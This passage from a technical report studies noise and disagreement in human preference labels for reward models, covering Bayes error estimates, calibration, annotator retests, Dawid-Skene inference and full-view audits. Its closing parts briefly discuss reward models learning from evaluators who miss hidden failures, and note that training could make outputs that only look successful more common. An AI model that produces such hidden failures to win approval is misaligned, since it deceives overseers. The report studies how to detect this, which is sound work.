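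In September 2026, Ushio and colleagues extended both FeeBee and the soft-label estimator to two other measures. Balanced error is the average of the error rates within the two classes. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. These are useful when one class is rare. If evaluators flag 1% of answers as harmful, a model that never flags anything has an error of 1% but a balanced error of 50%. The lowest possible balanced error is

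E[½ × min(η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ))]

where θ is the share of labels in the first class. When θ is one half, this is the ordinary Bayes error. Developers can ensure that balance in preference data by putting the two outputs in random order, so the balanced version adds nothing there. It would help with yes-or-no judgements of single answers.

### When the labels come from the wrong setting

Repeated labels avoid most of these problems, but they may describe a different task from the one the developer cares about. For example, the animal images discussed earlier come from CIFAR-10, while their repeated labels come from a companion dataset, CIFAR-10H. Ushio and colleagues found that the Bayes error estimated from the repeated labels was higher than a strong image classifier's error on the original labels, which should be impossible if both sets of labels described the same task.

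The labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10H came from different procedures. The CIFAR-10 photographs came from searches for words such as "cat" and were then shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. People afterwards removed pictures with the wrong label. For CIFAR-10H, people saw only the shrunken pictures and had to name what was in them, which is harder, so they disagreed more. Their votes may be a good guide to how people label blurry pictures, but they overstate the uncertainty in the original labels.

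The same could happen if a company collected repeated labels from hurried crowdworkers to find the limit for a reward model trained on experts' choices. The obvious remedy is to calibrate the crowdworkers' vote shares against a few expert labels. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outcomes occur. For example, if the first output is given a 0.7 probability of being chosen in a set of pairs, experts should choose it in 70% of them.

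### Why calibration is not enough

If the outputs in each pair are in random order, the first one wins half the time, so predicting a probability of 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated. But this prediction gives an estimated Bayes error of 50%, even if everyone agrees on every pair. Ushio and colleagues use a similar example, with two classes that don't overlap, to show that an estimate from calibrated probabilities can be 50% when the true Bayes error is zero.

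Less extreme cases have the same problem. Suppose half the pairs have η = 0.9 and the other half have η = 0.3, so the Bayes error is the average of 0.1 and 0.3, or 20%. A model that can't tell the two groups apart would be calibrated if it gave every pair a probability of 0.6, but the estimate would then be 40%. Calibrated probabilities are averages of η over groups of pairs. Averaging values on opposite sides of 0.5 partly cancels their distances from 0.5, which makes the labels look less predictable than they are. Calibrated probabilities can therefore make the estimate too high, but never too low.

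Ushio and colleagues prove that isotonic calibration gives the right Bayes error with enough data, as long as the distorted soft labels are in the right order. Each item needs a distorted soft label and one ordinary label from the right setting. The method sorts the items by their soft labels, then replaces those labels with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels.

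Suppose five items, in order, have the ordinary labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are out of order, so the method gives both their average, and the probabilities become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The estimated Bayes error is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/5, or 20%. With isotonic regression, this estimate always equals the lowest error rate that any single cut-off could achieve on the sorted list. Here, placing the cut-off after the first item gets one label wrong out of five. The order therefore matters. If the items are in order of their true η, the best possible predictor is a cut-off at the point where η passes 0.5. If the order is wrong, there may be no cut-off that matches that predictor, and in that case the estimate stays too high however large the sample.

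When the order is right, the estimate from n items is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

C × (n^(−1/3) + √(ln(1/δ)/n))

of the true Bayes error, for some constant C. If the soft labels also contain random noise with standard deviation σ, the bound gains a term proportional to σ, which more items do not reduce. This version also requires that the distortion never squeezes very different soft labels into nearly the same value. For soft labels based on m votes, σ is at most 1/(2√m), or 0.07 with 50 votes and 0.22 with five.

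Ushio and colleagues tested several calibration methods on images, text and the results of 32,829 submissions to a machine-learning conference. For the conference papers, reviewers' average scores served as distorted soft labels and the final decisions as ordinary labels. On FeeBee's scoring, isotonic calibration was among the best three of ten methods on five of the six datasets. An older method, Platt scaling, was in the top three on all six, although nobody has proved that it should work. A third method, beta calibration, scored more than 30 times worse than isotonic calibration on one image dataset.

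The labels in the conference data are the conference's own decisions, so even a repaired estimate measures only how predictable those decisions are. Ushio and colleagues describe it as the chance that an ideal reviewer would accept a bad paper or reject a good one, but it could be close to zero even if the conference consistently favoured the wrong papers.

The condition on order may be hard to meet for preference data. It requires that whenever crowdworkers favour the first output more strongly on one pair than on another, experts do too. If crowdworkers and experts apply different standards, as some of the votes in MultiPref might suggest, the condition fails on the pairs whose votes calibration would need to correct.

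### Plugging in a reward model's own probabilities

A cheaper method replaces the votes with scores from any reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into a probability for each pair, which can easily be put into the soft-label estimator.

If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the estimate equals the reward model's own error rate. On pairs with a probability of 0.7, for example, the model chooses the first output and is wrong 30% of the time, and the estimator also counts 0.3. A developer could get the same number by testing the model on new labels. This number is an upper limit on the Bayes error, but it doesn't show how much better another model could be. If the probabilities are badly calibrated, the estimate may not be an upper limit. A model that assigns 95% probability to every choice but is right only 75% of the time would produce an estimate of 5%.

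Isotonic calibration doesn't fix the shortcut. Sorting pairs by the difference between their two scores and finding the best cut-off gives roughly the same error rate, because a reward model already uses a cut-off at zero.

Some researchers use model probabilities in place of the true ones. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how many labels a company must inspect to catch careless annotators, which depends on how close the true preferences are to an even split. For four preference datasets, they used either the probabilities supplied with the data or those of a calibrated open preference model, reasoning that such models are very good at the task. Most pairs appeared to be close calls in three of the datasets and to have a clear winner in the fourth, Skywork. Where the probabilities came from a model, however, a value near 0.5 could mean that people are divided,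 or that they agree for a reason the model doesn't capture.

Given enough labels, researchers can test directly whether models are uncertain about the same cases as people. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared the uncertainty of eight image models with disagreement among human labellers. They used CIFAR-10H and FER+, a set of faces in which up to ten people judged each expression. A correlation of 1 would mean a model's uncertainty ranked the images exactly as human disagreement did. The correlations were 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+.

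Agreement between models was not a good guide either. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight models gave the same answer while the people were divided. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a single dissenting vote counts as division. If each of 51 labellers mislabelled 1% of clear images by accident, about 40% of those images would have at least one dissenter. The weak correlations are harder to dismiss, although the CIFAR-10H comparison again used labels from different procedures for the people and the models.

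Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the models were too confident because they learned from one fixed label per image, which doesn't show disagreement. Reward models may do somewhat better. A preference label is often one evaluator's own choice, so the training data show how people split across many similar pairs, and the usual loss favours models that reproduce that split. But a Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce every set of splits, as in the earlier example with three colours. To measure how far a reward model's probabilities are from the true ones, a developer would need many labels for each pair in at least a sample, and the shortcut was meant to avoid that expense.

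## What annotation studies show about the causes of disagreement

A developer can add better attention checks if evaluators are careless, decide whose choices count if their aims differ, and clarify the instructions if the task is unclear. The disagreement rate doesn't show which of these fixes is needed.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, lasting differences between annotators, and temporary lapses from causes such as tiredness. The researchers found signs of all three in a dataset where several people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Difficulty is the hardest to notice, because a misleading item can lead everyone to the same wrong label.

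### Agreement rates in earlier projects

Early language-model projects usually reported only how often people agreed. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists rates of 73% to 77% for summaries and 63% for answers judged on helpfulness and harmlessness. More recently, three people compared replies for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, and pairs of them agreed 58% of the time on average.

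The Cover–Hart inequality puts the Bayes error between 13% and 23% when agreement is 77%, between 25% and 37% when it is 63%, and between 31% and 42% when it is 58%.

The last two ranges are weakly supported. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes the 63% as agreement between the project's researchers and its annotators, who may come from different populations. The 58% comes from three people, and the two who agreed least, at 49%, also differed most in age and background. The projects also used different tasks, so the falling rates don't mean that evaluators have become less reliable.

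### Ten causes of split pairs

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of answers on which people disagreed, using the individual labels from two datasets. In MultiPref, evaluators compared two answers and rated one as much better or slightly better, or said neither was better. In HelpSteer2, evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the paper treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. It counted a pair as split if evaluators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference.

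| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Evaluators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Split pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Weighted kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

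The share of split pairs depends on how many people judge each pair. Suppose that on every pair, 88% of people prefer the same answer. Leaving aside ties and strength of feeling, two evaluators would split on 21% of pairs, while four would split on 40%. So a split rate of 39% is possible even when people mostly agree.

Zhang and colleagues drew up ten categories of causes from 100 pairs in each dataset that had split annotators. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to one pair.

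| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
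| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, the two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. One HelpSteer2 prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, while the other displayed a command line and waited for input.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes, but their coding only partly supports this. None of the ten categories covers an annotator who misread an answer or clicked carelessly, so the coders could not record such mistakes as a cause. They also coded only the pairs on which annotators disagreed. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so without codes for the pairs on which annotators agreed, nobody can tell whether length matters more where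 they disagree.

The frequencies are also rough. The three coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, even though they had helped design the categories. With so few pairs, a figure such as 24% has a margin of error of around ten percentage points.

The errors in the last row are false statements and other faults in the AI's answers. Some evaluators miss them, and others notice them but don't mind much. If one evaluator catches a false statement and another doesn't, they may still want the same thing, and a fact-check would settle their disagreement. So a missed error may be part of the cause of disagreement on up to a quarter of the split pairs.

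Unclear tasks raise a different problem, because a question can have more than one good answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent, since Malaya did so in 1957 but Malaysia was formed in 1963. The study asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, which would have been hidden if annotators had been forced to choose one winner.

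That figure doesn't show that people agreed on which answers were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted each answer independently at random with that probability, at least two answers would have won a majority on 80% of prompts.

### How reward models score split pairs

A good reward model should give similar scores to two answers that divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained several models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They used AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, to measure how well a small gap in scores identified the pairs where some people strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

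| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority choices | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for scores 1 to 5 | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

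The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. Training them on every label, instead of on majority choices that make a 3–1 vote look the same as a 4–0 vote, didn't help. A possible reason is that people feel strongly on both sides when two answers are very different, as when one refuses and the other complies, but the models learned to treat any large difference as a clear win.

The models in the last three rows predict a range of scores for each answer. The 2023 method comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues. The new method also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference, and it accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers alike. It detected more of the splits without losing accuracy. An AUC of 0.648 means only that the model ranks a random split pair above a random agreed pair about 65% of the time. A developer could use such a model to choose which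 pairs need more labels, but it can't replace those labels.

These results are also evidence against estimating the Bayes error from a reward model's probabilities, since the gaps between its scores gave almost no indication of where people disagreed. AI judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs where annotators were split and 73% of the pairs where they agreed.

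### What the same person's second answer reveals

Asking the same person twice can separate people who waver in their own choices from people who differ from one another, which neither the coding nor the reward models can do. Let η(z) be the probability that person z picks the first output of a pair, let η again be its average across people, and let V be its variance across people.

Two people drawn at random disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), and by the same reasoning someone asked twice gives two different answers with probability 2η(z)(1 − η(z)). The average of η(z)² is η² + V, so across people this self-disagreement averages 2η(1 − η) − 2V. Subtracting one rate from the other gives:

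disagreement between people − self-disagreement = 2V

Saravanan and colleagues prove an equivalent result. The next table applies it to the two 60/40 populations discussed earlier, with a mixed one between them:

| Population | Two people disagree | Self-disagreement | V | Bayes error, evaluator known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0 | 40% |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half 30% | 48% | 30% | 0.09 | 20% |
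| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | 0.24 | 0% |

In the middle row, the gap of 18 points is twice 0.09, so a little over a third of the disagreement reflects lasting differences and the rest reflects wavering.

Self-disagreement also limits how well a reward model could do if it were given the evaluator's identity. The Cover–Hart inequality applies to two answers from one person as well as to answers from two people. If self-disagreement is 30%, the Bayes error with a known evaluator is between 18% and 30%, and the true value in the table is 20%. This too is an application of the inequality, not a published result.

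The method assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given who they are and which pair they are judging. This assumption fails when people remember their first answer. If everyone chooses A 60% of the time, but on half of the repeats people remember their first answer and give it again, self-disagreement falls from 48% to 24%, and V appears to be 0.12 when it is really zero. People who change their minds for good between sessions cause the opposite error, because their lasting differences look like wavering.

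Paying annotators to be consistent could make the memory problem worse, because it would give them a reason to write down their answers. Liu and colleagues, in their work on catching careless annotators, propose basing pay on how often an annotator's repeated labels match. In their model, this often detects carelessness better than comparison with an expert, especially when many pairs are close.

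Sorting a single pair by cause takes far more labels than estimating an average over the dataset. For a pair that lies 0.1 from the cut-offs, on a scale where two opposed camps of equal size have a lasting disagreement of 1, the guarantee from Saravanan and colleagues requires about 15,000 repeats and 61,000 ordinary labels for 95% confidence. For the dataset average, labelling 1,000 random pairs, each twice by one person and once by another, gives an estimated gap within 8.6 points of the truth at 95% confidence.

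Repeats can't distinguish an evaluator who has no preference and picks at random from one who wavers, unless evaluators can abstain. They also can't separate differing values from differing readings of the instructions, though a developer could test for differing readings by giving half the evaluators clearer instructions and checking whether V is lower in that group.

If no annotator has answered the same question twice, researchers can still look for patterns in who disagrees. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping disagreement between groups. It beat ordinary methods of combining labels on synthetic data with such disagreement. On real data, it can preserve only the differences that follow the recorded backgrounds, and in PRISM those backgrounds explained very little about how people rate.

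### Retests of the same people

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports the most direct retest on AI answers. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
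|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68% |

If every change had been a switch to the other answer, self-disagreement would be 32%, and the Bayes error with a known evaluator would be between 20% and 32%. But participants could also rate two answers as about the same, so some changes may have been switches to a tie.

The sample is too small for firm conclusions. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a range of 57% to 79% for the overall rate, and the true uncertainty is greater because only ten people made the comparisons. The gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be chance. The pairs were also unusual, since an AI model had selected those where the stored facts made a substantial difference. Because each participant judged answers to their own questions, the study didn't measure disagreement between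 people, so there is no rate from which to subtract the 32%. A published rate from another project can't be used instead, because the formula needs both rates for the same pairs.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger retest, though not on AI outputs. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

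Depending on the case, people departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, which implies that two of a person's answers to the same case would differ roughly 11% to 32% of the time. Choices were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when the considerations were more balanced. Since everyone judged the same six cases repeatedly, one could calculate V from data like these.

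Some of the changes probably reflected shifts in how people decided rather than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models differed more when the sessions were further apart. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. A developer who treats such changes as noise would underestimate how much people differ at any one time.

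Longer gaps between rating rounds make people less likely to remember their answers, but leave more time for their views to change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated the same AI-generated images again after six months. Weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most changes were to a neighbouring score. Because this result comes from a single rater, it can't show how consistent raters typically are.

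*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that evaluators who went back and forth between two answers at least twice while reading were more likely to disagree with others, while those who reread text were more likely to agree. The link between going back and forth and disagreement suggests that some disagreement comes from attentive people making close decisions, though the correlation can't establish this.

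### How many raters a reliable average needs

Broukhim and colleagues studied how many people it takes to get a stable average rating. They took 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two possible answers, and made spoken versions of the answers. In February 2026, they reported results from 94 participants, who either read or listened to the answers and rated each from 1 to 100.

Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, which for a single rater is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers themselves. It was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. If a single rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is

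kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With about nine raters per answer, the formula gives a reliability of 0.74 for text, which Broukhim and colleagues describe as near good, and 0.81 for audio, which they describe as good. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.9 would take about 28 raters for text and 20 for audio. The difference between text and audio was not statistically significant.

These figures may be too optimistic for preference pairs because they reflect differences among all 200 answers, including differences between prompts, whereas a reward model has to rank answers to the same prompt. Low reliability can also occur because some raters are consistently stricter than others, which doesn't affect direct comparisons. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found single-rater reliability near zero for most qualities, largely for this reason.

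With enough raters, the average rating will be precise even when people disagree, for example when families and landlords want opposite boiler repairs. The average also depends on whether people read or hear the answers. Readers and listeners favoured the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, although the words were identical.

### Answers that may record no settled preference

So far, this report has assumed that each person has a fixed probability of choosing an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some responses record no preference at all. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have found that people give opinions on questions they have never thought about, and that rewording a question can change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the same of evaluators, especially on questions about values.

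They searched PRISM for people who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, they judged that 25 involved no real preference and that 14 involved one made up on the spot. Because they selected cases with large differences, these numbers don't measure how common such ratings are. The ratings also came from live conversations, where a greeting may deserve a different score depending on the alternatives.

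Ghafouri and colleagues also studied ratings of how harmful prompts were. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and raised the average harm rating by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that inconsistency does not average out like random noise. The scale may explain part of this effect, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore tend to raise the average even if everyone's opinions were equally settled.

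Wu tested whether evaluators notice when someone swaps their choice for the answer they rejected. Fifty people compared AI answers and then explained each decision. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified the answer they had rejected, though some explanations still matched the original choice. They may have missed the swaps because of poor memory or trust in the website, and Wu did not test whether they would have made the same choice again.

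The best reply is that a reward model doesn't need settled preferences. If people shown a certain pair consistently choose A 75% of the time, that rate is real and a model can learn it, even if nobody had an opinion beforehand. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a tendency can be worth training on. Some evidence also supports this reply. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human data into random halves and found a correlation of about 0.97 between them. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people said that their written description of how an AI should behave still fitted them after about 22 months. However, they were looking at their old answer when they said so, and Wu's experiment is a reason not to rely on that kind of agreement.

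The reply is enough if the target is what people choose under the same conditions. It is weaker if the target is what they value, because a bias that most evaluators share, such as a liking for longer answers, would also produce a stable average. An ordinary retest would miss this bias, since it repeats the question with the same wording and layout. Changing the wording is a better test. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts that meant the same thing, though for only three pairs, and found that 71% differed by no more than 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30.

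## Whether feedback can reveal what the evaluators did not see

Repeating or rewording a question shows how settled people's answers are, but it can't show that everyone lacks the same fact. If none of the evaluators knows that the pump on an invoice was never fitted, asking them again won't reveal it. A developer needs information from outside the labels to discover the missing fact.

### Different values can explain the same choices

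Two evaluators may both pick the invoice that lists a new pump, one because they want a working boiler and believe the pump was installed, and the other because they like detailed invoices, even though they know the pump is missing. Their labels are identical, but a reward model for the first evaluator should penalise false invoices, and one for the second should not.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because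 a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more situations need not help identify the reward function.

The same thing happens with preference pairs. If evaluators choose A over B 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that A is worth 2 more than B. But the choices would look the same if B were worth 2 more and evaluators tended to pick the option they liked less.

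Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't resolve the ambiguity, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that a person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, or wants the opposite of everything they do. A realistic explanation needs much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a realistic explanation also gives another that fits equally well and is about as simple.

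Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about absurd and reversed explanations for any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and support this with examples.

The theorem doesn't make reward learning hopeless, because developers always start with some assumptions. The Bradley–Terry formula, for example, assumes that people tend to choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions. Even a weak assumption, such as that people want software to work, rules out the reversed explanation, but developers still can't tell from it whether a particular evaluator thought the software worked.

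### Inferring the truth from agreement

Doctors who examine the same patient may disagree, and there may be no way to check who is right. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to use patterns of agreement to estimate the right answers and each doctor's error rates. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate the error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

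A simplified version with three evaluators shows why this can work. Suppose evaluator i correctly identifies the better output with probability aᵢ, whichever output that is, and let eᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1. An evaluator who guesses has e = 0, and one who is always right has e = 1. If their errors are independent given the truth, two evaluators agree with probability

aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) = (1 + eᵢeⱼ)/2

Suppose the first and second evaluators agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The products of their e values are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and the first evaluator is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second evaluator and 70% for the third, all without knowing any of the right answers.

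The equations have a second solution, in which the evaluators are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. This is the same kind of reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. We can rule out this solution by assuming that evaluators are usually right.

Now suppose that on a fifth of the pairs, the worse output looks better to every evaluator because they all lack the same fact. They still pick the better-looking output as often as before, so their agreement rates don't change.

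| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| True accuracy, independent errors | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| True accuracy, all misled on a fifth of pairs | 74% | 68% | 62% |

When all three evaluators agree, the method estimates a 98.8% chance that their choice is right, but the true chance is 79%. More evaluators would make this overconfidence worse. With enough of them, the method would estimate a probability near 100% for its choice on every pair, and a fifth of those choices would still be wrong.

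Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, used agreement to test whether a model is more accurate than the people who label its test data. They prove two limits. The first is that the annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement rate. That rate includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which hardly changes it when there are many annotators. If any two members of a large group agree 73% of the time, for example, the group's average accuracy is at most about 85%. The bound holds because two annotators who are both right must agree. The proof also assumes that one annotator is at least as likely to be right when another is right as when the other is wrong.

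Second, a model's true accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined answer. This assumes that when the combined answer is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. If this lower limit is higher than the upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. On SNLI, a dataset in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, Xu and colleagues estimated that the average annotator was at most 88% to 90% accurate and that the best model they considered was at least 92% accurate.

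The first limit still holds when everyone lacks the same fact, but the second can fail. In the example above, a model that always picks the output that looks better agrees with the majority of the three evaluators 90% of the time. Its true accuracy is only 80%, because it repeats their shared mistakes.

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers (finding the most common colour and finding the most common shape), using 100 images for each. When the majority of ten annotators got the shape wrong, the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time and the stronger one 89%. These percentages match 11 and 17 out of 19 images, so the test was small. The models had also learned from computer-generated examples, whereas a reward model learns from evaluators' choices and so is much more likely to share their mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true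 labels wherever possible to check the assumptions.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

Another approach is to work out what evaluators think happened and interpret their feedback accordingly. Lang and colleagues showed what this approach would leave undetermined if the developer knew the evaluators' beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré asked whether a less exact account of those beliefs would be enough.

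In one of their examples, an evaluator rates blocks of code. The features that matter are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Only one block contains a vulnerability, and the evaluator misses it. The ratings therefore carry no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and even a reward function that favors them would fit the ratings perfectly.

Adding a block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator thinks the first block is valid, misses its vulnerability and rates it 3, but rates a similar block with an obvious vulnerability −7. The vulnerability lowers the rating by 10, so the developer can correct the first block's rating to −7 without asking the evaluator to look again.

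Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no return ambiguity. With the fifth block, the model is complete, even though the evaluator still misjudges one block.

The correction depends on knowing that the first block had a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it. A developer who knew this could tell the evaluator. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs is more useful when the knowledge is hard to pass on, for example when an AI system represents facts about code that its evaluators don't understand.

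Nobody has a full list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré also define "covering" models. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the other allows. For example, an evaluator might have a single concept of "unsafe" code, while the developer's model has separate features for leaked passwords and memory errors. Giving both features the same value reproduces whatever the evaluator thinks of unsafe code, so the developer doesn't need to know that the evaluator groups them together. Lang and Forré prove that if a model covers the true one and is complete, any feature values that fit the feedback give the correct returns.

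These two requirements conflict because a more detailed model is more likely to cover the evaluator's concepts but has at least as much ambiguity as the true model. For example, if the evaluator has only ever recognised unsafe code by its leaked passwords, the detailed model leaves the value of memory errors undetermined, an ambiguity that the evaluator's own single-feature model does not have.

Lang and Forré propose building a covering model from the internal features of a large AI model. They draw on sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They hope each human concept will be a weighted sum of the AI's features. The same weights would have to work both for what really happened and for what the evaluator believes happened.

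This remains a proposal, since Lang and Forré report no experiment with real evaluators and nobody has shown that an AI model's features cover human beliefs in this way. The main theory also assumes that evaluators can give exact numerical ratings, though an appendix considers choices between pairs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* gives a reason to test the belief model separately, because in its analysis more comparisons reduce the error from limited sampling but not the error from a wrong model of the hidden state.

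*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, tries a simpler version. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. Such an adjustment needs some prior idea of which judgements are unreliable, and evaluators' choices alone can't provide that if they all miss the same error.

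### Auditing a sample with a full view

A full-view audit does not require a model of the evaluators' beliefs. The developer takes a random sample of pairs, shows evaluators everything relevant, and compares their choices with the original labels. This means opening the casing for the boiler repairs and, for the software agent, running the program after reading the log.

If an audit of 300 pairs finds no reversals, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true reversal rate is below about 1%. The chance of finding none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, where r is the true rate, and this chance is 5% when r is 0.99%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without a reversal. If the audit of 300 found six reversals, the rate would probably be between 0.7% and 4.3%.

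These figures assume that each reversal is a real change of verdict, but single labels are too noisy for that assumption to hold. If two evaluators who see the same information disagree on 27% of pairs, an audit based on single labels would find about 81 reversals in 300 pairs, even if the extra information made no difference. The developer could instead compare majority votes, with enough voters to make each majority stable.

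The developer could also have a second group relabel the same pairs with the original, partial view. If full-view labels differ from the original ones on 32% of pairs and the second group's labels differ on 27%, the extra information accounts for about five points of the disagreement. With 300 pairs, the margin of error on that difference would be about seven points, treating the two rates as independent, so chance could explain it. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 640 pairs.

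An audit can also show how evaluators value what they previously couldn't see. In the earlier example with three outcomes that looked like two, ordinary labels couldn't determine whether a hidden failure was worth −10, −1 or 17, with no attempt worth 0. If a tenth of apparent successes are hidden failures, auditing 300 apparent successes should uncover about 30. Evaluators who know about the failure would almost never choose it over no attempt if it is worth −10, would choose it about 27% of the time if it is worth −1, and would almost always choose it if it is worth 17. Thirty such comparisons would be enough to tell these cases apart.

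Rare failures are harder to find. If one apparent success in a thousand is a hidden failure, an audit of 300 has a 74% chance of finding none. The audit's upper limit of 1% on the rate of hidden failures would still be correct, but training a system on the scores might make hidden failures much more common. The limit applies only to outputs like those in the sample, so the developer would have to repeat the audit after training.

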